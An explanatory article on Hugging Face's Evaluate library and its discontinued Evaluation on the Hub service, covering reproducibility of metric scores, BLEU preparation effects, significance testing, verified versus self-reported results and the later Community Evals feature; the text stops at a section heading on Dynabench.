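# Evaluate and Evaluation on the Hub: the Hugging Face evaluation tools co-authored by Douwe Kiela

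## What problems in model evaluation were the two tools meant to solve?

Evaluate and Evaluation on the Hub are two tools for testing machine-learning models. Hugging Face, a company that runs a public site for sharing such models, released Evaluate in May 2022 and Evaluation on the Hub in June. Evaluate is an open-source code library for computing scores. Evaluation on the Hub was a free service that ran the tests itself, so users needed no code. Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues described both tools in *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (2022), which they posted in September and presented in December at EMNLP, a large annual conference on natural language processing.

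The September version lists nineteen authors, all at Hugging Face, with Leandro von Werra first and Douwe Kiela last. Kiela is one of five who gave a contact address. The entry in the ACL Anthology, the field's public archive of papers, is under Von Werra and colleagues and lists only the first ten authors, so searching there for Kiela's name may miss the paper. Kiela had joined Hugging Face that January as director of research, as he told Potts and Yu (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He now works at Google DeepMind, according to AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Douwe Kiela*, which is consistent with the account from unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

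### How testers score a model

Take a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. To score it, a tester needs a test set, which here means reviews that the model did not see in training and that people have already labelled. Suppose the set holds 100 reviews, 90 positive and 10 negative. The model gets 88 of the positive ones right and 4 of the negative ones, so its accuracy, the share of right answers, is 92%. That looks good until one notices that it missed six complaints out of ten. A second score, F1, is harsher. For the negative reviews it combines precision (of the 6 reviews that the model called negative, 4 really were) with recall (the model caught 4 of the 10):

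F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

A metric, such as accuracy or F1, is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that researchers use to compare models on a task, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores. Hugging Face's site, the Hub, keeps each model, dataset and piece of scoring code in its own repository, a folder that preserves every earlier version. A page called the model card documents each model, including the scores its developer reports.

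Suppose a rival model scores 94% on the same 100 reviews, two more correct than the first model's 92. The standard error of a 92% score on 100 items is about 2.7 points, so another hundred reviews might well reverse the order. A significance test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

### Reproducibility, centralization and coverage

Von Werra and colleagues sorted the faults of existing practice under these three names.

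The first problem von Werra and colleagues describe is reproducibility. A score depends on small choices that developers often leave out of their papers, such as the random seed (the number that determines the chance events in training) and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose rather than ones learned in training). Developers also often skip the statistical tests that would account for this variation, so von Werra and colleagues consider many self-reported comparisons unreliable.

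The scoring step also adds variation, because scores depend on how the text is prepared. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and scored them several times with BLEU, a metric based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. The original text scored 25.5. Putting everything in lower case raised the score to 26.9. Tidying the punctuation and splitting the text more aggressively into tokens, the units BLEU counts, raised it to 27.8. Most papers in the field would treat a lead of 1.1 BLEU points as good evidence of a better system, but text preparation raised the score by about twice that much without improving the translations. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of translation papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers, often with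 no way to know whether the preparation matched.

Von Werra and colleagues wanted to centralize evaluation because the code for it was scattered. They list about fifteen packages that compute metrics, which follow incompatible conventions and sometimes give different results for nominally the same metric. Documentation was poor. Whenever a dataset or metric changed, researchers had to update old results themselves, and several groups would end up doing the same work.

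Coverage is a problem because the field mostly reports accuracy and similar metrics, which leave out a model's speed, its fairness across groups of people and its robustness when the input changes. Kiela gave Potts and Yu the example of an engineer who has to fit a model onto a small device and may gladly give up some accuracy for efficiency. An academic who wants first place on a leaderboard will do the opposite, so a single accuracy figure meets only the academic's needs.

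### How well the evidence holds up

To show how practice had changed, von Werra and colleagues drew ten papers at random from each year of the EMNLP proceedings over two decades. The average number of datasets and metrics per paper rose, while fewer papers reported a significance test. Ten papers are too few to estimate a single year's share precisely. If five of the ten report a test, the true share for that year could be anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The full sample of about 200 papers is more reliable, and a fall of 20 percentage points between its early and late halves would usually be detectable. The survey can therefore support a claim about the direction of change at one conference, but hardly one about how steep the fall was or when it began.

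A larger sample supports the direction, at least. Marie and colleagues read 769 machine-translation papers from 2010 to 2020, 40 to 115 per year. The share with a significance test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016.

Von Werra and colleagues also rely on earlier studies of the field, and they misreport two of them slightly. They write that a replication study of 255 papers could replicate only 63% of the results, but that figure is the share of papers, not results. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%, counting a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. He chose papers that interested him, worked alone and deliberately avoided the original authors' code. He found no link between a paper's year of publication and whether he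 could reproduce it, which casts some doubt on talk of a recent crisis.

A larger problem with using Raff's 63.5% here is that it is evidence about how researchers describe their methods, and only weak evidence about how they test them. He kept no record of why attempts failed, but from memory he blamed unclear notation, missing steps in the algorithm, gradients that authors had not written out and unreported hyperparameters. He succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where authors answered his emails, and in 1 of the 24 where they did not. A shared library of metrics supplies none of the information those authors gave him.

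Von Werra and colleagues make a second small error when they report that 99.8% of translation papers used BLEU, although researchers had proposed 108 new metrics in the same decade. The original figure, from Marie and colleagues, is 98.8%. The difference is unimportant. Marie and colleagues' more telling finding is that 74.3% of the papers used BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human judges. In 2019 and 2020, the share was 82.1%. Of the 108 newer metrics, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences they surveyed, apart from the papers that proposed them.

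This reliance can produce a wrong ranking. In a 2020 translation contest, one Japanese-to-English system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than another, and the difference was statistically significant. But human judges ranked the other system first, and it also scored slightly higher on chrF, which compares characters rather than words. A researcher who followed good statistical practice but relied on BLEU would have picked the wrong system. This is a fair reason to treat coverage and reproducibility as separate problems.

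Some of this has improved. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They also estimate that the share of reproducible work rose from 28% to 64%, but that estimate is less certain because they reran no experiments. Instead, they applied success rates from an earlier replication project, which had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data and 5 of 15 with data alone. Those samples are very small for an estimate covering a decade of research.

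Statistical practice looks much worse. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers a different source of noise, the training run. Of 40 release reports for open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), four mention more than one training run or give a spread across runs. The expense of training a large model twice probably explains much of the second finding, but cost cannot explain the first, because a significance test on existing results costs almost nothing.

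Missing settings remain a problem too, and a bigger one now that researchers test agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They could not decide which to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, the programs that pass the task to the model and carry out its actions, and this unstated difference may account for much of the gap. In 2021, by comparison, an unstated choice about tokens could move a BLEU score by two points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older static tests, and scored each from 0 to 1 on how fully it disclosed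 its procedure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. Only two of the twelve gave the model's settings in full, and none of the eight agent papers disclosed what the runs had cost. The averages are rough, since they come from a single auditor and twelve papers.

### Kiela's case, and the premise behind the tools

In *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, a talk at the AKBC conference on automated knowledge base construction, Kiela (2022) made a broader complaint than the paper did. He argued that models' remarkable progress on benchmarks meant either that the field was done or that it had a measurement problem. He thought it was the second, since systems that "outperformed humans" on a test plainly did not do so in the world. Progress had also sped up. Potts and Yu recalled in the interview with Kiela that models took about 20 years to pass the estimated human score on MNIST,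 a test of reading handwritten digits, about ten on the image benchmark ImageNet, and less than one on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it is saturated and its scores no longer distinguish them.

"Self-reported results cannot be trusted," Kiela said, because even honest developers can get very different results from small differences in implementation, including in the scoring code. Nobody could easily run old models on new datasets to check. He also objected to leaderboard culture, in which researchers tune their models to a ranking based on accuracy alone. And he doubted that benchmarks measured what people care about. In his view, people want a system that can work with them on its task in the way they expect and in their interest, or, in a phrase he borrowed, one that is "helpful, harmless, honest".

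The two tools address only part of this complaint. A service that runs the model itself removes the need to trust a developer's reported score, and a library with many metrics encourages people to measure more than accuracy. But the tools don't update saturated datasets, and they can't measure honesty until someone devises a metric for it. In the same talk, Kiela presented a different remedy for saturation, the Dynabench platform, where people write new test items to try to fool current models.

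The tools rested on Kiela's premise that people will follow best practices if doing so is easy. The remaining question, he told his audience, is how easy one can make it. He had made much the same point to Potts and Yu that April about model cards, which he liked but thought nobody would read if they grew too long. On this view, researchers skip significance tests and extra metrics mainly because they are a nuisance, and most would adopt them if they were the default or took a single click.

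The record in machine translation gives some reason to doubt that easier tools lead to better evaluation. Free software for significance tests existed throughout the years in which Marie and colleagues found that fewer papers used such tests. SacreBLEU, a free tool from 2018 that standardizes how text is prepared before scoring, was gaining users by 2020 but was still far from general use, even among researchers who copied BLEU scores from other papers. Researchers may also have motives that easier tools don't address. Marie and colleagues suspect that people stay with BLEU to compare their results with earlier work, and they found peer reviewers who were suspicious of a paper without it.

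The growth in shared code fits Kiela's view better. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with open code was already rising by about 4 percentage points a year before 2019, when the first of the five conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist, and rose by nearly 6 points a year afterwards. They credit a broad movement toward open science. Cheap and convenient code hosting may also have helped, but their data can't separate the two effects.

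## How does the Evaluate library standardize measurement?

The Evaluate library consists mainly of evaluation modules, small programs that each have their own repository on the Hub and share the same few commands. Von Werra and colleagues divide them into metrics (such as accuracy, F1 and BLEU), comparisons and measurements. A comparison reports how two models' outputs on the same test differ, for instance whether one model's lead could be due to chance. A measurement needs no model. It describes a property of a dataset, such as the share of duplicate entries or the imbalance between labels.

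A user loads a module by name, gives it the model's predictions and the references (the right answers), and asks for the result. Hugging Face's official introduction, *A quick tour*, computes accuracy this way for four predictions, two of them right, and gets 0.5. If a model produces predictions in batches, the user can add each batch as it comes and compute the score at the end.

When several machines split a large test, the library gathers all their predictions in one place before it computes any scores, because many metrics can't be calculated by averaging the scores from each part. For example, the average of the F1 scores on two halves of a test is generally not the F1 of the whole. Another command, combine, bundles several metrics, so that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all come from the same predictions.

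### Why the implementation matters

BLEU scores vary with how the text is prepared, as Marie and colleagues found, and the formula shows why. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives it as

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's tokens that also occur in the human reference, p₂ the share of its two-token sequences, and so on, usually up to p₄. The weights wₙ are normally equal. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a translation shorter than its reference. Every term depends on counting tokens, but the formula does not define a token.

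In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in twelve language directions under several common ways of splitting text. The scores for a single direction varied by about one point on average. German to English varied most, from 31.2 to 33.0. He then tried to work out which method seven influential papers had used. He could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

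His remedy was SacreBLEU. It takes plain text, splits the translation and the reference in the same way, and downloads standard test sets itself so that users never handle the references. It also prints a line recording the settings, the test set and the software version. The test set's name matters because one popular English–German set from 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Post's precedent was parsing research (the analysis of sentence structure), where one shared scoring program had kept results comparable for almost thirty years.

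Evaluate extends this idea to dozens of metrics, with one version-controlled implementation of each. Some ambiguity remains, since it offers BLEU, SacreBLEU and a Google variant. Von Werra and colleagues recommend SacreBLEU, but users can choose any of the three.

A fixed default can also give researchers the same wrong score when their data is unusual. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives the example of glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". SacreBLEU's default setting splits off each asterisk as a separate token, so matching asterisks raise the score. One pair of gloss sentences scores 25.61 by default and 10.18 with the splitting turned off, which is the recommended setting for glosses.

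### Two worked examples

Both examples use invented numbers. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cases are negative, and a model answers "negative" every time. Its accuracy is 95%. But it finds none of the 50 positive cases, so its F1 for the positive class is zero:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives) = 0 / (0 + 0 + 50) = 0

Hugging Face warns in the accuracy module's documentation that the metric easily misleads when the classes are unbalanced. A user who combines accuracy with F1 will see the problem, but the library doesn't require this.

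Now suppose that two models take the same test, and on 40 cases only one of them is right: model A on 30 and model B on 10. McNemar's test, one of the library's comparisons, uses only these 40 cases, since cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't favour either. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and one would expect a split near 20–20. The test measures the distance from that split:

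(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

The corresponding probability, or p-value, is about 0.0016.

This test has several forms. The module's code (Hugging Face, 2022) uses the chi-squared approximation with one degree of freedom and no continuity correction, an adjustment that makes the test more cautious. The statistics package statsmodels uses an exact calculation by default. For a 30–10 split, the exact p-value is about 0.0022, so the conclusion is the same. The conclusions may differ when there are few disagreements. For a 5–0 split, the Evaluate module gives 0.025 and the exact test gives 0.0625, so only the Evaluate result is significant at the usual 5% threshold. Reports of this test should therefore name the form used.

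The module's documentation also contains a mistake, though the code is correct. Hugging Face's *Comparison Card for McNemar* prints the formula without brackets around the denominator, so someone who followed it literally would compute 400 / 30 + 10 and get 23.3.

### The Evaluator

The modules score predictions that the user already has. The library's Evaluator also generates the predictions. It takes a model, a dataset and a metric, runs the model, and returns the score with some timings. It supported four tasks when von Werra and colleagues wrote their paper. Hugging Face's *Using the evaluator* now lists ten, including translation, summarization and speech recognition.

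In one example, a model labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative with 91.8% accuracy. It takes 12.7 seconds, which the Evaluator reports as a latency of 0.013 seconds per review and a throughput of 79 reviews per second. Latency here is one divided by throughput, so the two figures give the same information. Hugging Face advises readers to take the timings "with a grain of salt", because they include text preparation and depend heavily on the hardware. They are useful mainly for comparing models on the same machine.

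Another example compares seven models that find the names of people, places and organizations in text. The best has an F1 of 0.969 and processes 83 sentences per second. A smaller model has an F1 of 0.961 and processes 411. Kiela's engineer with a small device would probably take the smaller one. Oddly, the smaller model has the higher accuracy, 0.994 against 0.882. Hugging Face does not explain this, but the first model probably labels the opening word of a name differently from the dataset, which would lower its accuracy on single words but not its F1 on whole names. If so, running both models through the same code did not make their scores fully comparable.

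The Evaluator can also attach a confidence interval to a score by bootstrapping. For a test of 1,000 reviews, it draws 1,000 of the model's results at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some reviews appear several times in the new list and others not at all. It computes the accuracy of that list, then repeats the process, by default 9,999 times. The spread of these accuracies estimates how much the score would vary across different test sets of the same size, and the 95% interval covers roughly the middle 95% of the accuracies. The model runs only once, and the method works for metrics such as F1 that have no simple formula for their error.

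In Hugging Face's quick tour, a bootstrap with 200 resamples gives an interval of 90.6% to 94.1% around an accuracy of 92.3%. That width is realistic, since Hugging Face's two tutorials show accuracies of 93.4%, 92.3% and 91.8% for the same model on 1,000 reviews from the same dataset. The quick tour shuffles the dataset without fixing the random seed, so the accuracies probably differ because each run drew a different 1,000 reviews.

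The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which test items were chosen. It leaves out variation between training runs, which was part of the reproducibility problem that von Werra and colleagues set out to address. It is also off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluator* reference page. That is a strange choice for a tool built on Kiela's premise that people follow best practices when doing so is easy.

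### Documentation cards and community modules

Each module has a documentation card that explains its purpose, range of values and known weaknesses, and gives code to copy. The card for perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, warns that values from different datasets are not comparable if the models or the text preparation differ. Von Werra and colleagues also wanted the cards to teach users, for example by steering them from BLEU to SacreBLEU.

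Anyone can add a module. A single command creates a repository on the Hub from a template, and the contributor fills in the scoring code and the card. Nobody reviews the result, and other people can load it immediately by giving the contributor's username and the module's name, although this means running a stranger's code.

By May 2026, Hugging Face's *Metrics* catalogue listed 55 of the library's own metrics and about 320 from users. More than 70 of the user entries still had the template's placeholder description, "TODO: add a description here". Fifteen user entries were copies of ROUGE, a metric for summaries, with the original's description. Users had also added five versions of CodeBLEU, a metric for program code that had no official version in the catalogue.

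This looks a lot like the scattered code that the library was supposed to replace. The damage is smaller than one would expect from the numbers, because a bare name such as "rouge" always loads the official version and a user has to ask for a copy explicitly. The risk is that a paper could report "ROUGE, computed with Evaluate" after using an altered copy, and readers could not tell. Giving the module's full name and version would solve this.

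Open contribution also brings in metrics that a small central team would probably never write. Users have added a version of BLEU for Chinese, an error rate for dialectal Arabic speech and a similarity score for SignWriting, a script for signed languages. Official modules can also differ from the original code. The official module for SARI, a text-simplification metric, treats zero divided by zero as one instead of zero and, according to its description, corrects an "alleged bug". Both changes may be improvements, but they may make a SARI score from Evaluate differ from one computed with the original script. On balance, open contribution seems worth keeping, though a basic check for empty descriptions would take little work.

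### Testing language models for bias

In October 2022, two of the paper's co-authors, Sasha Luccioni and Meg Mitchell, published a Hugging Face post, *Evaluating Language Model Bias with 🤗 Evaluate*, showing how to use the library to test for three kinds of harmful language rather than task performance. In each test, a model completes three short prompts about each of two groups, and a module scores the completions. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, generated the text for the first two tests.

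| Test | Prompts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: share of completions that a hate-speech classifier flags | Sentences about people at work, with "he" or "she" | GPT-2 | 0 for "he", 0.33 for "she" |
| Polarity: how favourably the text portrays a group | Openings about truck drivers and chief executives | GPT-2 | Truck drivers 0.32 lower on positive, 0.14 higher on negative |
| Hurtfulness: share of completions with a hurtful word | "The lesbian should work as a", "The gay should work as a" and similar | Not named | 0.33 for "lesbian", 0 for "gay" |

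These figures illustrate the procedure but provide almost no evidence about the models. With three completions per group, a single one moves the toxicity score from 0 to 0.33, and one word, "hooker", accounts for the whole difference in hurtfulness. The prompts are also flawed. In the hurtfulness test, "The lesbian was hired a" is missing the "as" in its counterpart, "The gay was hired as a". The truck-driver prompts already mention danger (one begins "Truck drivers are even a high-risk group"), so more negative completions may reflect the prompt more than any model bias against the profession. One of the three executive prompts is about a chief experience officer.

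Luccioni and Mitchell present the tests as a demonstration of the tools but also describe the results as evidence of bias. They call the available datasets initial steps and say their categories are often reductive, as when a dataset treats gender as two paired terms. They advise against taking such results as the "whole truth" about a model's bias and recommend using several of the metrics together.

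### Limits and current status

In 2022, Von Werra and colleagues acknowledged several gaps in Evaluate. Most of its metrics were for text, and most had been developed and tested on English and other languages with plentiful data. Some modules also needed large downloads. For example, MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text, uses a version of GPT-2 of more than 3 GB by default, which excludes people with slow connections.

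Results did not yet include identifiers for the versions of the metric and the dataset, which was the most serious gap for a library about reproducibility. A sample results file from May 2022 in the quick tour records the versions of Evaluate and Python, but not those of the metric or the dataset. SacreBLEU had been printing its settings, test set and version since 2018.

As of late November 2026, the latest release of Evaluate was 0.4.6, which came out on 18 September 2025, according to Hugging Face's *evaluate 0.4.6* (2025). PyPI Stats' *evaluate* shows that the library was still downloaded 5.5 million times in the 30 days to mid-April 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "evaluation" keyword* listed 2.93 million downloads a month in July 2025, though the two services may count differently. Neither figure measures the number of users, because PyPI Stats' total may include automated installations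 and many people probably install Evaluate only because another package needs it. Ecosyste.ms listed 222 packages that depend on it.

Development has moved away from Evaluate. On the library's download page, Hugging Face now recommends LightEval, which it calls "newer and more actively maintained", for testing large language models. To test how well a language model answers science questions with Evaluate, a tester has to find the questions, write the prompt and extract the answer from the model's reply before a metric can score it. Each of those choices can change the result. LightEval packages them as ready-made tasks, and Hugging Face's *Lighteval* reports that there are thousands.

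LightEval can also run models through many systems, including commercial services that don't release their models, whereas the Evaluator was designed around Hugging Face's own software for running models. LightEval saves the result for every test item, so a tester can read the wrong answers, while Evaluate's modules normally return only the totals. Evaluate remains useful to someone who already has predictions and needs a score, especially for classifiers, image models and speech recognizers, which LightEval was not designed to test.

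## How did Evaluation on the Hub test a model, and what replaced it?

Researchers who score a model with Evaluate run the test themselves. With Evaluation on the Hub, users only filled in a web form, and they could test models they did not own.

### From request to leaderboard

A user chose a task, a dataset and one or more models on the form. The service computed a standard set of metrics for each task, and the user could add others from the Hub. Hugging Face had stored default settings for many datasets, so one click was enough.

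The request went to AutoTrain, Hugging Face's system for training and running models without code. According to Hugging Face's *Model Evaluator*, AutoTrain first prepared the dataset, and every 15 minutes a scheduled program started any requests that were ready. AutoTrain then ran each model and computed its scores with the Evaluate library. The service also saved the individual predictions on the Hub so people could study a model's mistakes.

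When the job finished, a bot opened a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) to add the scores to the model card. If the model's owner accepted it, the scores appeared on the card and on a leaderboard for the dataset. The owner could keep the scores off both by closing the request, but Von Werra and colleagues point out that other people could still see them because the closed request stayed public. This was a weak safeguard, since someone comparing models on a leaderboard had little reason to search the closed requests of a model that was missing from it.

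The leaderboards mixed self-reported results with verified ones, meaning scores that the service itself had computed.

Hugging Face lists nine kinds of task that Evaluation on the Hub could handle, including text and image classification, translation and summarization. Von Werra and colleagues therefore overstated its scope when they wrote that anyone could evaluate "any model on any dataset". They put its reach at over 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets, but these figures seem to count what the Hub hosted, not the tests the service had run. On the service's discussion page at Hugging Face, users asked for speech recognition and object detection. One user reported that the service failed on datasets that require permission to download, and another reported that two successive tests of one model had left conflicting entries on its card.

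### The dog-food records

In June 2022 Lewis Tunstall, the paper's second author, trained a small demonstration model and uploaded it to Kiela's account, as the change history in Hugging Face's *resnet-18-finetuned-dogfood* (2022) shows. The model sorts photographs into dogs, fried chicken and muffins. Many of the dogs look like fried chicken or muffins, which makes the task harder, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the Dog vs. Food (a.k.a. Dog Food) Dataset*.

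The model card listed an accuracy of 0.896. The next day the bot opened a pull request, *Add evaluation results on lewtun/dog_food dataset*, to add an accuracy of 0.847 on the test split, the part of the dataset its owner sets aside for testing. The file history on Hugging Face shows that Kiela's account accepted the request, and the card has listed both figures since.

Hugging Face does not explain the difference of about five percentage points between 0.896 and the service's 0.847. The card's training log lists a third accuracy, 0.916, from the end of the single pass through the training data. Of the three figures, only 0.847 comes with a named split, and even that entry lacks the dataset's version, which another tester would need to repeat the test exactly.

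The bot proposed twelve scores, but five of them are the same number. The standard set of metrics therefore gave users more than accuracy, but fewer than twelve distinct results. Precision and recall can be averaged over the three classes in several ways. Macro-averaging computes a score for each class and takes the mean, which gives a precision of 0.885 here. Micro-averaging pools all the images before computing a score. If each image has exactly one label, every mistake counts once as a false positive, for the class the model predicted, and once as a false negative, for the correct class. Pooled precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal the accuracy, 0.847, and so does recall weighted by class size.

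In Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results on the sasha--dog-food config of sasha/dog-food*, the bot gives another model, an image classifier, an accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of 1.0, all marked as verified. But the service had computed these scores on the training split. Developers normally fit a model to the images in that split, so a perfect score may mean only that the model has memorized those images. It is very poor evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

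"Verified" meant that Hugging Face's service had computed the score. Nobody had checked that the test was sound, and the service evidently accepted a job that tested a model on training data. A rule against training splits would have been a simple fix. One user complained that testing a model on several splits of the same dataset made the results ambiguous, and another complained that the service's results did not match a local evaluation.

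### Why the service's scores became "self-reported"

By December 2024, the demonstration model's page on Hugging Face labelled both the service's result (0.847) and the developer's (0.896) as "self-reported", probably because Hugging Face had changed how it marked its own results.

At first, the mark of a verified result was the line "verified: true" in the model card. Model cards are text files that owners can edit, so an owner could have typed the line in. Hugging Face then introduced a token, a string showing that a result came from the service. The bot sent owners a pull request to add it, including one on 5 December (Hugging Face, 2022). Owners had to accept the request if they wanted their results to "remain listed as verified", in the words of a request that one owner accepted. Another request was still open two years later.

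The demonstration model's card on Hugging Face has the old line but no token. The site probably labels any score without a token as self-reported, although Hugging Face does not explain the label for this model. If so, an owner could make Hugging Face's measurement look like the developer's claim by ignoring a request. A visitor to the page would reasonably conclude that the developer had reported two conflicting accuracy scores.

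### The extension to language models

In October 2022, Hugging Face extended the service to zero-shot tests of language models, which means tests without any training on examples of the task. In the method that Hugging Face's *Very Large Language Models and How to Evaluate Them* (2022) describes, the model never writes an answer. Each test item has a prompt and several possible completions. The service attaches each completion to the prompt and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the completion's tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

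score = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

It then normalizes the totals and checks whether the correct completion scores highest. Suppose two completions differ only in the pronoun, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.5 and "she" 0.3. If the remaining words have a combined probability of 0.01 in both cases, the totals are ln(0.005) = −5.3 and ln(0.003) = −5.8, so the completion with "he" scores higher.

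Every extra token lowers the total, so the normalization matters when completions differ in length. Hugging Face's post does not give the formula, and one user asked on the discussion page where to find the code.

The service accepted models with up to 66 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Loading a model of that size could take 35 minutes. A test with 2,000 sentence-length examples took 3.5 hours, or about six seconds per example.

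As a demonstration, Hugging Face tested several sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. The completions for each item differ only in the pronoun, and the one that goes against the stereotype counts as correct, such as "she" in a sentence about a developer. The larger OPT models chose the stereotyped pronoun more often than the smaller ones. Hugging Face describes this as inverse scaling, where performance on a task falls as models grow.

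A model with no preference would score about 50%, and a model that scored 100% would be biased in the other direction, so a higher score is not always better. A small model may also score near 50% because it has barely learned which occupations people associate with men or women. The trend comes from a single family of models, but it is still informative because every model was tested on the same items. Hugging Face also notes that the trend agrees with results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

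### Closure, and a central leaderboard

Hugging Face closed the service about 17 months after its launch. Tunstall archived the project on 27 November 2023, according to the change history of Hugging Face's *leaderboards*. In a notice, Hugging Face says that the project "has been archived" and refers people who want to evaluate language models to a collection of leaderboards, but gives no reason for the closure. Users had already reported server errors, and one had asked, "Is this actually working?" By June 2026, all three of the service's web apps showed runtime errors on Hugging Face's *Evaluation on the Hub*. Hugging Face's current guide, *Evaluate on the Hub*, does not mention the service.

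Hugging Face continued central testing in a narrower form on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where it ran language models on a fixed set of benchmarks. The leaderboard evaluated over 11,000 models from 2023 onwards, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. Users could no longer choose the dataset, so every model in a given version of the ranking was tested on the same benchmarks, and nobody could request a score on a training split.

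From June 2024 the leaderboard used six benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Hugging Face had revised it because open models' scores were levelling off, which was the saturation Kiela had complained about. Hugging Face has since archived this leaderboard too.

### Community Evals

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which takes nearly the opposite approach and collects scores that other people have computed. The company explains in *Community Evals* (2026) that papers, model cards and evaluation sites often report different scores, and that the field has no single reliable source for them.

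To turn a dataset into a benchmark, its owner adds a file that specifies the test, and Hugging Face must then approve it. The company started with a shortlist of four. The file's format comes from Inspect AI, an open-source framework for testing language models. For example, the file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects, identifies the question and answer in each record, sets a prompt for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and makes o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the grader. Developers who follow this file cannot pick a more helpful prompt or a more lenient grader, which removes some of the unstated choices that make published scores hard to compare.

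The scores go into a small file in the model's repository. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. The dataset's version, the date, the source and notes on the setup are optional, and the documented format has no field for a margin of error. Hugging Face's two examples use different scales, 20.90 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.412 for GPQA. Unlike Evaluate's results in 2022, Community Evals has a field for the dataset's version, but many people will probably leave it blank.

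Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model through a pull request. The score appears immediately, labelled "community", and stays visible while the request is open. In the 2022 service, a score reached the leaderboard only after the model's owner accepted it. Owners can still remove a disputed score by closing the request. Since March 2026, benchmark maintainers have also been able to hide a model whose results they doubt.

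The owner's veto could bias the rankings. Suppose five people test a model honestly, and their scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of two points. If the owner closes every request except the one with the best score, that score will on average be about 2.3 points too high (assuming normally distributed errors).

A score gets a "verified" badge if it has a valid token from a test run with Inspect AI on HF Jobs, Hugging Face's service for running code on its machines. Hugging Face wrote in the announcement that the badges prove results can be reproduced, but the documented condition covers only where the test ran and with which software. As in 2022, a verified score can come from a poor test. The model may also have seen the questions in training, and Hugging Face acknowledges that Community Evals won't stop this or solve saturation.

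Benchmarks can now use other frameworks, such as MathArena for a 2026 mathematics contest. Scores from those frameworks cannot earn the badge, going by its documented condition.

The main loss in Community Evals is the common pipeline. Every verified score in Evaluation on the Hub came from Hugging Face's own service, whereas a Community Evals leaderboard can rank a verified score beside one reported by the model's developer and another that a user copied from a paper. This is a step back by Kiela's standard that self-reported results cannot be trusted. The labels reduce the problem for readers who look at them. Researchers can also filter the scores automatically, because the leaderboard data includes each score's source and verified status, according to Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*.

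In return, the system can cover models and tests that would have been too expensive or impossible for the old service to run. Hugging Face's documentation uses as an example a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, six times the 2022 limit. It also shows how to retrieve the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which two reports had differed by about ten points. The 2022 service had no task type for agents. Community Evals can list agent scores, but a reader who sees a score without its scaffold would have the same problem as Moghadasi and Ghaderi.

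Outside projects can supply some of the missing detail. EvalEval, which keeps detailed records of evaluations, can send a score to Community Evals with a link to the full record. That record holds the settings used to generate the answers, the test software version and any data on individual items.

It is still unclear how widely people will use Community Evals. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* described early reactions as limited but largely positive. In December 2026, Hugging Face still called the feature a work in progress, and new benchmarks needed the company's approval.

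## How do the tools relate to Dynaboard's evaluation as a service?

Kiela helped build a similar service before he joined Hugging Face. Von Werra and colleagues trace the idea of evaluation as a service, in which people submit a model and a third party runs it, to two 2021 papers that Kiela co-authored at Facebook AI. One describes Dynabench, a platform for collecting test data, and the other describes Dynaboard, which added a service for scoring models. Tristan Thrush worked on both papers and on the Hugging Face paper.

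### Dynabench

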